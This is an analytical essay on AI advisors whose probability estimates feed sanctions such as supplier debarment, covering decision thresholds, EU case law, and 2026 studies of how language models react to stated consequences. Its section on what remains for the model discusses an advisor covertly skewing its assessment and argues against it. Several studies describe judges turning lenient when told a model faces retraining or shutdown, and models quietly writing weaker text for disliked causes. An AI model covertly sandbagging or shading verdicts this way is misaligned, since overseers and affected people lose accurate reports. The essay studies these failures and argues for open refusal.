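These totals leave out the burden of the hearings. At 0.3 units each, 40 hearings would add 12, and the provisional entries would still do less harm than the permanent ones. Listing all 288 is a bad policy in every row. Provisional entries make a carelessly set threshold far less harmful, but the agency still has to correct the threshold.

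For most suppliers, it would be better to wait until the hearing ends before listing them. A fraudulent firm does 0.1 units of harm in the month, so waiting has an expected harm of 0.1 × p, which is less than that of provisional listing whenever p is below 0.952. This threshold is the same as before because one month does a tenth of each permanent harm. Provisional listing is therefore an emergency measure for the strongest cases, or for those in which a month's delay is dangerous.

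The gain also depends on speed. If the hearing takes a year and the honest firm loses 12 units while it waits, the threshold rises back to 0.923. An entry that lapses by default gives the agency a reason to hurry, because doing nothing ends the listing. Expiry dates on final entries eventually end wrongful sanctions that nobody had the money or the nerve to appeal. Compensation matters partly because an agency that has to cover the losses of every honest firm it ruins will find a threshold of 0.5 expensive, even if its officials get more blame for missed fraud.

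An advisor can't anticipate every change in an agency's procedure. An agency that introduces provisional entries may lower its threshold from 0.952 to 0.75 overnight. An advisor trained to understate its probabilities because bans were permanent would then be protecting honest firms from a harm that the new procedure has already reduced.

### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Some critics think that certain uses of prediction should not go ahead without a special justification. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that make decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions of their future. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential applications, including tools that predict rearrest, child maltreatment and loan default. They found at least partial evidence that each of seven objections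 applied to all eight.

Several of the objections would apply even if forecasts were perfect. If a court knew that a defendant would miss the trial, jail might still be the wrong response, because help with getting to court might work too. People also need a way to challenge errors in their data, and providing one takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive. According to Wang and colleagues, defendants cannot correct the criminal history that COMPAS, an American risk tool, uses to score them. They blame a similar lack of recourse for the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the state wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the government eventually resigned.

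The other objections are about accuracy, such as the claim that nobody can predict social outcomes well. Better models could weaken these, although Wang and colleagues argue that no technical fix removes them. Their conclusion is milder than their title, because they call such systems only presumptively illegitimate. This means that the developer and the agency must justify the system before using it, by answering 27 questions on the paper's project website. At present, critics usually have to prove harm afterwards. The developer and the agency need a stronger justification when the consequences are severe, when the system imposes a burden rather than granting an opportunity, and when the person cannot go elsewhere. A permanent bar from a profession, imposed by the only body that can impose it, meets all three conditions.

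Wang and colleagues limit their critique to predictions about individuals, so it does not cover questions about the past, such as whether a supplier forged an invoice last year. Within that scope, though, it weakens the case for solving the problem with a more honest advisor. If an agency has no good reason to bar people on the basis of forecasts, a well-calibrated forecast may only make the practice easier to defend.

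### When producing a score counts as a decision

European law has had to settle whether a company that only supplies a probability shares responsibility for decisions based on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions required by a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

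The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this article to credit scores in the SCHUFA case. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) recounts that a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked what data the agency held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions.

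That defence relies on Jeffrey's division of labour, and the court rejected it. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Counting only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

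The judgment places duties on the company that produces the score but does not require the score to change, so it is compatible with an advisor that reports 0.96 to everyone. If customers follow the score almost every time, the vendor cannot escape those duties by labelling it as advice. Having an employee approve every score does not remove the duties either. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that guidelines from European regulators require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review".

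The protection has gaps. The GDPR covers only people, so a limited company on a supplier blacklist cannot rely on Article 22, although a sole trader can. Britain, where the barring service operates, now has different rules. Since 5 February 2026, its law has permitted most significant automated decisions as long as certain safeguards are in place, according to Rijo.

A later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, dealt with what the person is entitled to be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, but the information she later received from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that her credit was very good. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling, which gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a description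 of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest the result. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

An agency could produce this kind of explanation for an AI advisor's assessment by rerunning the file with one item changed. If removing the three payments lowers a supplier's probability from 0.96 to 0.30, the supplier knows it has to account for those payments. This is more dependable than asking the model why it gave 0.96, since the model may offer a plausible reason that did not affect the probability.

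### Oversight duties that start in 2027

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Evidence about human review is needed to judge whether such people correct many errors.

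These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and some national authorities did not yet exist. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

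According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the oversight duties apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs a credit-scoring advisor in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely, though the GDPR would still apply.

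### Six years from complaint to fine

The largest penalty so far for automated sanctions shows how slowly existing law works. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and telling drivers too little about it. Sterling reported the decision for Reuters four days later in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and the European Data Protection Board published an official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, on 8 October.

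The authority found that Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, for example when software flagged a detour as an attempt to inflate the fare. It also found that the systems suspended drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

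In the undisputed part of the case, the authority treated temporary suspensions as decisions with significant effects, because drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended. An agency that provisionally lists a sole trader with no human involved may therefore violate the same prohibition. The month on the list does less harm than a permanent entry, but the trader could still lose income needed for rent.

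The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, records that a human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, so the fine came about six years after the complaint. The fine does not repay the drivers, and a Swiss group that helped them is preparing a class action for compensation. Individual claims can move faster. An appeal court in Amsterdam ruled in April 2023 that Uber had to explain algorithmic decisions to drivers, and in October ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

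This delay is the main weakness of leaving everything to the institution. The advisor is already reading files, and a hearing that becomes compulsory in 2030 will not help a care worker whom an agency bars in 2026.

### What remains for the model

An advisor that knows its assessment will be used in an unjust procedure can say so or ask for a person to take the case. If nobody reads its objections, it can refuse to assess the case. It could also covertly weaken the assessment, for example by reporting 0.49 instead of 0.8 or by leaving the worst evidence out of a summary.

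An advisor that covertly weakens its assessment damages the safeguards that the institutional view relies on. The hearing panel and any appeal tribunal would both work from a report that the advisor had already skewed. The company's explanation would also be false, because the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company to describe the principles it actually applied, and it cannot do that if its model secretly applied a principle of leniency. If the advisor openly refuses to give an assessment, the record stays accurate because everyone can see that the assessment is missing.

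Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, takes the same position. The constitution it published for them in January 2026 says Claude should express disagreement by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. It also says that Claude would be dishonest if it deliberately delivered a watered-down result and presented it as its best work. Claude doesn't always have to explain why it is declining, but it should make clear that it is. According to the constitution, Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive action, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. Claude should strongly prefer such steps to drastic action on its own, and for now it should practically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

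OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood at the end of 2025, similarly says a model should either help or refuse openly, and not sabotage the task with an intentionally wrong answer. It also says that models acting on a user's behalf should limit side effects, particularly ones that are hard to undo, and should not appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. Both documents discuss irreversibility mainly for actions the model itself takes, such as deleting files. An advisor only writes a report, but the same reason for caution applies when a line of code turns any score above 0.8 into a permanent ban, because the report is then the last point at which anyone could pause the process.

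Refusal has its own risks, because the advisor usually can't see the whole procedure. Like abstention, it can clear a firm or block it, depending on how the agency treats cases without an assessment. It can also let fraudulent firms avoid a hearing that would have cleared the honest ones. And if the agency switches to another vendor's model, the refusal changes nothing for the suppliers. An advisor should therefore ask what happens after it answers, and refuse only when it has good evidence that a permanent sanction follows with no notice and no one reviewing the case.

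The developer is often better placed to refuse. Before selling the system, it can ask to see the rule the agency will apply to the scores, and it can make notice and a hearing conditions of the contract. This takes weeks, whereas a new law takes years. It also fits Wang and colleagues' demand that developers and agencies justify a system before they use it. The model then doesn't have to infer an agency's whole procedure from one file. A buyer can still misdescribe its procedure or change it after signing, so the contract should let the developer inspect how the agency uses the scores and withdraw the service if the hearings stop.

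## How language models react when told what their answer will cause

An advisor must know what its answer will cause before it can refuse a case or ask for a person because of the stakes. It usually learns this from a consequence statement, a sentence or two in its instructions. Ideally, the statement would change what the advisor does with its probability estimate, in the right direction and by the right amount, without changing the estimate itself. Several experiments from 2026 test this by giving models the same material repeatedly and changing only the statement. Most of the models fell short of this ideal, though the newest did much better.

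### Softer verdicts for every fate

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges change their verdicts when told what will happen to the model under evaluation. The researchers used a fixed set of 1,520 answers to prompts from three public test sets, split equally among good answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals and plainly harmful answers. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1) labelled each answer safe or unsafe under four different instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

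The baseline instruction stated only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The other three each added a different consequence: models with consistently low scores would be retrained, models with low safety scores would be shut down permanently, or models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users. The main measure, verdict shift, is the percentage of answers a judge calls unsafe with the consequence statement minus the percentage without it. A negative shift means the judge became more lenient.

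On the two safety test sets, the share of answers judged unsafe fell most for DeepSeek-R1 on the subtly harmful answers in HarmBench. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the deployment statement, a drop of 9.8 points, or about 15 of 150 answers. All three judges rated fewer of these answers unsafe under every statement than at baseline.

A judge weighing consequences should have become stricter when high scores led to wide deployment, because a lenient mistake would expose millions of people to an unsafe model. It should also have reacted more to a permanent shutdown than to retraining, as Gupta and colleagues predicted. But on the same HarmBench answers, DeepSeek-R1 shifted by −7.1 points for retraining and only −2.3 for shutdown. Irreversibility had no consistent effect, so these results give little reason to trust a model to demand more proof before an irreversible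 sanction.

Many of the other effects were small or went the other way. On WildGuard, the second safety set, the deployment statement raised the share of subtly harmful answers that DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe from 34.9% to 37.2%. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 combinations of judge, test set, answer type and statement as lenient, but they include combinations with no change. In their full tables, the share called unsafe fell in 46 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. The average shifts for each judge and statement in those tables range from −0.3 to −2.7 points, smaller than the −2.2 to −3.5 in the paper's summary. On the third set, made up of general questions, DeepSeek-V3 called more refusals unsafe under all three statements, by up to 11.3 points.

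Part of the shift may come from the extra text about an evaluation rather than from the stated consequence. Each consequence statement was a short paragraph marked as important, and the baseline had nothing in its place. A neutral paragraph of the same length would have separated the two explanations. A judge might also have applied the warning to itself, because it is a model and the text mentions only "models" with low scores.

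DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The researchers searched 4,560 of these passages for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or stakes and found none. If that is right, an official who read the reasoning would see no sign that the consequence had affected the verdict. But a count of zero is surprising, because the search list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect occasionally in discussions of dangerous chemicals. The search could also have missed paraphrases.

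These verdicts decided what happened to a model, so the effect may be larger or smaller when a person's job is at stake. The judges shifted more on ambiguous answers, which still matters to an agency because it most needs help with ambiguous files.

### A penalty of 100 points

A consequence statement can also give the stakes as a number. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a test called RiskEval. They asked ten models exam questions and told them the scoring rule. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. The models also stated their confidence.

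If a model's confidence is c, answering earns an average of c − (1 − c)λ points. This is zero or more when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least 0.09 when λ is 0.1, 0.91 when λ is 10, and 0.99 when λ is 100. When λ is 20, the threshold is 0.952, the same as for debarring a supplier in the earlier example. A model that answers with 50% confidence at that penalty has an expected loss of 9.5 points.

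The ten models went on answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly moved either, which is what an advisor that reports the same probability regardless of the consequences should show. The failure was in the decision. Wang and colleagues measured it with policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model did what its own confidence and the penalty called for. Here are four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

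| Model | Average confidence | Policy consistency | Score from its own decisions | Score with an outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The scores are points divided by 1 + λ, so that a large penalty does not dominate the results. For the last column, Wang and colleagues kept each model's stated confidence but used the formula to decide whether its answer counted. This raised all ten models' scores, by between 0.31 and 0.69.

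That gain is easy to overrate, because none of the ten models finished above zero on this test, and a model could have scored zero by abstaining every time. The rule helped mostly by discarding answers and did little to identify the questions a model could get right. It also depends on the model's confidence. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest policy consistency of the ten because its confidence was often high enough to justify answering, but many of those answers were wrong, so it finished last even with the rule. An agency that applies its own threshold in code therefore still needs a calibrated advisor.

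The instructions may have contributed to the failure, because they included "provide your best answer" alongside the option to abstain. Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide, which changed very little, but they kept the request for a best answer. Many of the models were small or cheap versions from 2025, and two of the three question sets had only 128 questions at each penalty. The developers of a training method called Reinforced Hesitation tested 11 models and also found that stated penalties rarely produce abstention.

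Models also tend to answer when they should abstain if nobody mentions a penalty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that often had no good answer, for example because they left out a necessary fact, rested on a false assumption or concerned something unknown. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models often register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. A penalty in the instructions therefore has to overcome a strong tendency to answer.

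Models that are offered help can also ask for it too often. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could answer alone or consult an expert. All seven sometimes consulted the expert even when the scoring rule guaranteed that a correct answer from the expert would score lower than a wrong answer of their own. The expert's reliability only weakly affected their choices. An agency that adds an escalation option could therefore go from too few referrals to too many, including some to reviewers who are less reliable than the model.

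### The right number on the wrong error

RiskEval applies the same penalty to every wrong answer. A decision about a sanction can be wrong in two ways, with different consequences, so an advisor also has to match the penalty to the right kind of error. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four models details from the medical records of 768 women, such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and asking whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low.

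The instructions used one of 11 ratios to state how bad a missed case of diabetes was compared with a false alarm. A missed case could be 20, 10, 5, 3 or 2 times as bad, the two could be equally bad, or a false alarm could be worse by the same five multiples. The researchers worded each ratio in three equivalent ways. They then recorded the log-odds of "high", the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of writing "high" to its probability of writing "low". This measure picks up changes too small to alter the answer.

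In the mirror test, the log-odds should rise when a missed case becomes 20 times as bad instead of twice as bad, and fall when the same change is made to a false alarm. A model passes if most patients' results move the right way in both comparisons. If it is only reacting to the larger number, the log-odds will move in the same direction both times.

A model could pass the mirror test and still behave erratically at the multiples in between (3, 5 and 10), so the coherence test includes them. For each patient, it checks whether the log-odds generally follow the correct order across the five multiples for missed cases and, separately, across the five for false alarms.

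Four models and three phrasings make 12 pairs, and only 2 passed the mirror test. Both were larger models with the original phrasing. The average changes in log-odds for the larger models were:

| Model and phrasing | Missed case goes from 2 to 20 times as bad (should rise) | False alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad (should fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, "the cost of a false negative is…" | +0.71 | −0.24 |
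| Llama-3.1-70B, "…times as costly" | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, "…-fold more serious" | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, "the cost of a false negative is…" | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, "…times as costly" | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, "…-fold more serious" | −1.45 | +0.08 |

The same two pairs did best on the coherence test, with 78% of patients in the right order on both sides for Llama and 85% for Qwen. The most alarming result is in the last row of the table. When the instructions made a missed diagnosis more serious, Qwen's odds of writing "high" fell by about three-quarters on average, and they moved in the right direction for only 2 of the 768 patients. An official who tested only the first phrasing would have thought that this model took the consequences of errors into account.

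The two smaller models failed with every phrasing, often because the larger number had the same effect whichever error it described. With the original phrasing, Qwen-2.5-7B shifted by +0.27 in both comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that all four models contained the necessary information. A simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to identify which error was worse according to the instructions, and to rank patients by risk about as well as standard statistical methods. But the models did not reliably combine the two when they chose a word. The researchers have not yet altered that internal activity to confirm where the process fails.

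When the instructions did not state the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms, all four models favoured flagging people. Qwen-2.5-7B labelled 98% of the women who developed diabetes as high-risk, along with 72% of those who did not. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 93% and 53%. That default may be reasonable when a flag leads to an inexpensive follow-up test, but an agency that used a similar one to debar suppliers would ruin many honest ones.

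The study is limited to one dataset and models from 2024, which had to answer in one word with no room to reason. The pass rate also depends on which multiples are compared, because Llama-3.1-70B passes with all three phrasings when the multiple rises from 2 to 10 instead of from 2 to 20. A model can pass by moving in the right direction, even if it moves by the wrong amount.

### What the newest models do

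More capable models are much better at handling statements of how serious one kind of error is compared with another. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three smaller or cheaper models, each at three levels of reasoning. The models had to decide whether patients in 1,248 written cases needed emergency care. The researchers asked for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and for a decision in another. In some of the decision conversations, they stated in plain language that missing an emergency was, for example, 10 times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The ratios ranged from a missed emergency being 100 times as serious to an unnecessary referral being 100 times as serious.

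The researchers then used each model's referrals to infer how much worse it treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral. If a model refers nearly everyone whose probability is above 1/11 and nearly nobody below it, it is acting as though a missed emergency were 10 times as bad. When the GPT and DeepSeek models could reason first, they acted on ratios close to the stated ones across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the stated ratios when they had little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the most extreme ratios.

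A muted response matters for permanent sanctions because they call for extreme ratios between the harms of the two possible errors. Suppose an agency says that a wrongful debarment is 20 times as bad as a missed fraud, but its advisor acts as though the figure were 8. The advisor will recommend debarment when the probability of fraud reaches about 0.89, instead of 0.95. If a supplier's probability of fraud is 0.90, the advisor will recommend debarment, which has an expected loss of 2 units, where one unit is the harm of a missed fraud. Not debarring the supplier has an expected loss of 0.9.

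Without a stated ratio, the models' defaults again varied widely, from moderately to strongly in favour of avoiding missed emergencies, and they changed with the amount of reasoning. Stating a ratio can therefore improve decisions without improving the underlying predictions. GPT-5-mini caught about 50% more emergencies, with no more unnecessary referrals, when instructed to treat a missed emergency as 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. However, this result covers only 64 clear emergencies, which probably come from just four original cases, since each original appears in 16 versions.

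These results qualify the more pessimistic findings from RiskEval and the diabetes records, but they do not show why a model refers fewer patients. It may have raised its threshold, which is the appropriate response to the stated costs, or lowered its estimate of the danger. The decisions would be the same, but a lowered estimate would mislead an auditor or anyone else who uses the probability. The triage experiment could not detect this shading because the model was never asked for a probability after being told the costs.

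*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested only six small models, of up to 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases written using public data from fields such as finance, medicine and education. Each model first estimated the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, it was given the same evidence and told how bad each kind of error would be, then gave a probability and a decision together.

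The probability should not have changed, but before any extra training it moved by an average of between 0.16 and 0.24 when the models answered directly, after allowing for random variation between repeated answers. The researchers report the size of the movement but not its direction, so the answers may have shifted towards caution or varied in no consistent direction. Either would be serious for an advisor, because a change of 0.2 could take a supplier from 0.96, just above the threshold for debarment, to 0.76, far below it.

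Between a quarter and a half of the direct decisions also contradicted the probability in the same response. Reasoning step by step reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models. The instructions sometimes left out one or both costs, and when the small models answered directly, they correctly said which costs, if any, were missing only 11% to 43% of the time. An advisor with this weakness could recommend a ban without mentioning that it hadn't been told how bad a mistaken ban would be.

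Stated confidence held steady in RiskEval but not in this experiment, and the reason is unclear. Models in RiskEval estimated how likely their own answers were to be right. Here they estimated how likely an event was in someone else's life, and mentioning consequences may influence that kind of estimate more easily. The two studies also used different models. A frontier model whose decisions take account of the stated consequences may still change its probability in response to them.

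### Weaker writing for a harmful cause

An advisor that writes a summary could also react by writing it less well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this in essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They told each of seven models that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular cause if its text won. Panels of three AI judges then compared pairs of texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

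When the cause was harmful, the judges preferred the text in only 40.5% of the comparisons that had a winner. The other text in each pair came from the same competition with no sponsor, so an even split would have meant no effect. The rate was lowest for grant abstracts, at 29.9%. The researchers had removed outright refusals, so the model appeared to be doing the job in the texts that remained. Someone reading one of them alone could easily miss that it was worse than the model's usual work.

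Promising a good outcome did not improve the models' writing. Zhou and Ackerman first ranked each model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of outcomes. Promising a highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one produced a win rate of 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better writing than no stated outcome. The models were capable of better writing, since directly urging them to perform well produced a win rate of 76.8%.

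A barring agency's advisor might write a thinner summary because it treats the bar as a harm. The evidence for this is suggestive at most. The researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and barring a proven abuser is not obviously one of them. The task most like an advisor's report, describing a technical incident, had a win rate of 46.9%, close enough to 50% to be chance. The judges were themselves AI models, and the researchers did not test the most capable models because of the expense.

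### How a sentence can outweigh a number

The judges in *Context Over Content* shifted their judgments after reading a short paragraph about retraining, while the models in RiskEval kept answering even when the penalty was 100 points. No experiment has yet given the same model the same case with both kinds of statement, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most plausible explanation is that a model has to do a calculation to respond to a penalty, but not to respond to a description of what will happen.

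To respond correctly to a penalty, a model must convert it into a threshold, compare that threshold with its own confidence and act on the result, even if that means not answering. If any step fails, the model's behaviour stays the same or changes in the wrong direction. The diabetes study fits this account, because the models represented both the risk and the costs internally but did not combine them properly. So does the triage study, in which the models that had trouble with ratios were mainly small or had no chance to reason.

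A description of someone's fate can influence a model's verdict even if the model doesn't weigh the consequences, because each word it writes depends on all the text before it. A passage about safety audits and permanent shutdown can make a mild verdict more likely, whether or not mildness serves anyone's interests. This would explain why the judges became lenient even when leniency would expose millions of people to an unsafe model. It also fits the writing competition, in which urging had a strong effect but valuable outcomes had none.

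*JevOut* (2026) shows that an ordinary-sounding passage can lead a model to the wrong answer. The study added natural-sounding background to multiple-choice questions without changing the correct answer. In one example, a sentence about the consequences for future generations led a model to choose the wrong definition in a question on climate ethics. The sentence was relevant to the subject but not to what the question asked.

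The wording of a claim also affects which way a model's verdict shifts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that inspect the work of other AI systems. Asking a judge to check for a particular problem had much less effect than asserting that the problem was there. Assertions from a supposed expert had the most influence. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than a false claim of success did. This is the opposite of the leniency that Gupta and colleagues found, but a single case file could produce both effects. A referral to a barring agency typically opens with an employer's confident statement that the worker did something wrong, and the instructions may then describe what a bar would do to the worker's life.

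In the experiment on seeking help, giving models the expected score for each option also made their own answers less accurate. Unrelated text reduced accuracy much less. Explaining the arithmetic to an advisor may therefore not improve the result, at least if the advisor has to assess the case in the same response.

A model's good behaviour may also depend on features of the text that should not matter. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas and either stated a person's gender and race or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. Decisions that went against the person were 4.4 percentage points more common with the hardest puzzles, and the increase remained when only correctly solved puzzles were counted. The researchers suggest that an explicit label resembles a fairness test and prompts the behaviour that training rewarded.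 An advisor might similarly be careful when its instructions announce a permanent ban, but not when it has to infer the ban from the paperwork.

If this explanation is right, an agency should separate the assessment from the consequences. In one conversation, it would give the advisor the evidence and ask only for a probability. Code would compare that probability with the sanction threshold. In a second conversation, the agency could describe the sanction and ask whether a person should take the case, but the answer could not change the recorded probability. This keeps the agency's description of the sanction away from the estimate, but the advisor may still learn of the sanction from the evidence itself, such as a form with "barring referral" at the top.

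## Whether human review corrects the model's errors

Passing a case to a person protects an innocent supplier only if that person is able and willing to disagree with the model. Escalation and the oversight duties in European law both depend on this, and American courts have relied on it too. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) recounts how Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence, although the sentencing judge had cited risk scores from COMPAS, whose formula is secret. The court thought it enough that the scores did not determine the sentence and that judges could disagree with them. The chapter argues that a judge who can't see the reasons for a prediction can't tell how much weight it deserves.

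### How often a reviewer can be wrong

Suppose an advisor puts a supplier's probability of fraud at 0.9. As before, a wrongful debarment does 20 units of harm, a missed fraud does 1 and a review costs 0.3. Suppose also that the reviewer always upholds the case against a guilty supplier, but wrongly upholds it against a share q of innocent ones, who are then debarred. Leaving the supplier unlisted has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Escalating has an expected loss of

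0.3 + 0.1 × q × 20 = 0.3 + 2q.

Escalation is therefore better when 0.3 + 2q < 0.9, or q < 0.3. If the reviewer wrongly upholds 30% or more of the innocent cases, the agency does at least as well by dropping the matter without a review.

The limit depends heavily on the probability:

| Probability of fraud | Best choice without a review | Review helps if the reviewer wrongly upholds fewer than |
|---|---|---|
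| 0.50 | Leave unlisted | 2% of innocent cases |
| 0.70 | Leave unlisted | 7% |
| 0.90 | Leave unlisted | 30% |
| 0.95 | Leave unlisted | 65% |
| 0.975 | Debar | 40% |

Weaker cases include more innocent suppliers, so a careless reviewer does more damage in those cases. At 0.975, the agency would debar the supplier without a review, at an expected loss of 0.5. The review has to prevent enough of that loss to cover its cost.

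A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to q, which depends on how the reviewer handles the cases that the model got wrong. At a probability of 0.9, an official who upholds every case is right 90% of the time but corrects none of the model's errors.

### Reviewers who see a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning,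 compared with 84.9% for the others. All participants were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, made that comparison with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute breathing trouble. On decisions where nearly all of the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time, and those who saw the predictions did so 50% of the time.

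Experienced reviewers catch more of a model's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions, and a real system might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways.

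Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 instances where the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times. This happened in 15 of the 23 instances where the physician thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where no source seemed to support it.

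The Disclosure and Barring Service's AI summaries also include citations. A caseworker who finds a passage that seems to support a summary may stop looking for pages that contradict it.

The 17 reversals are 35% of those 48 instances. If supplier reviewers would clear every innocent firm on their own, but gave in to the advisor at that rate, escalation at a probability of 0.9 would have an expected loss of about 1.0, slightly worse than leaving the supplier unlisted. The sample is small, and the 95% interval, about 22% to 49%, includes the 30% limit. Exam questions also differ from fraud files, so the result can't estimate how an agency's reviewers would do, but it gives an agency reason to measure them.

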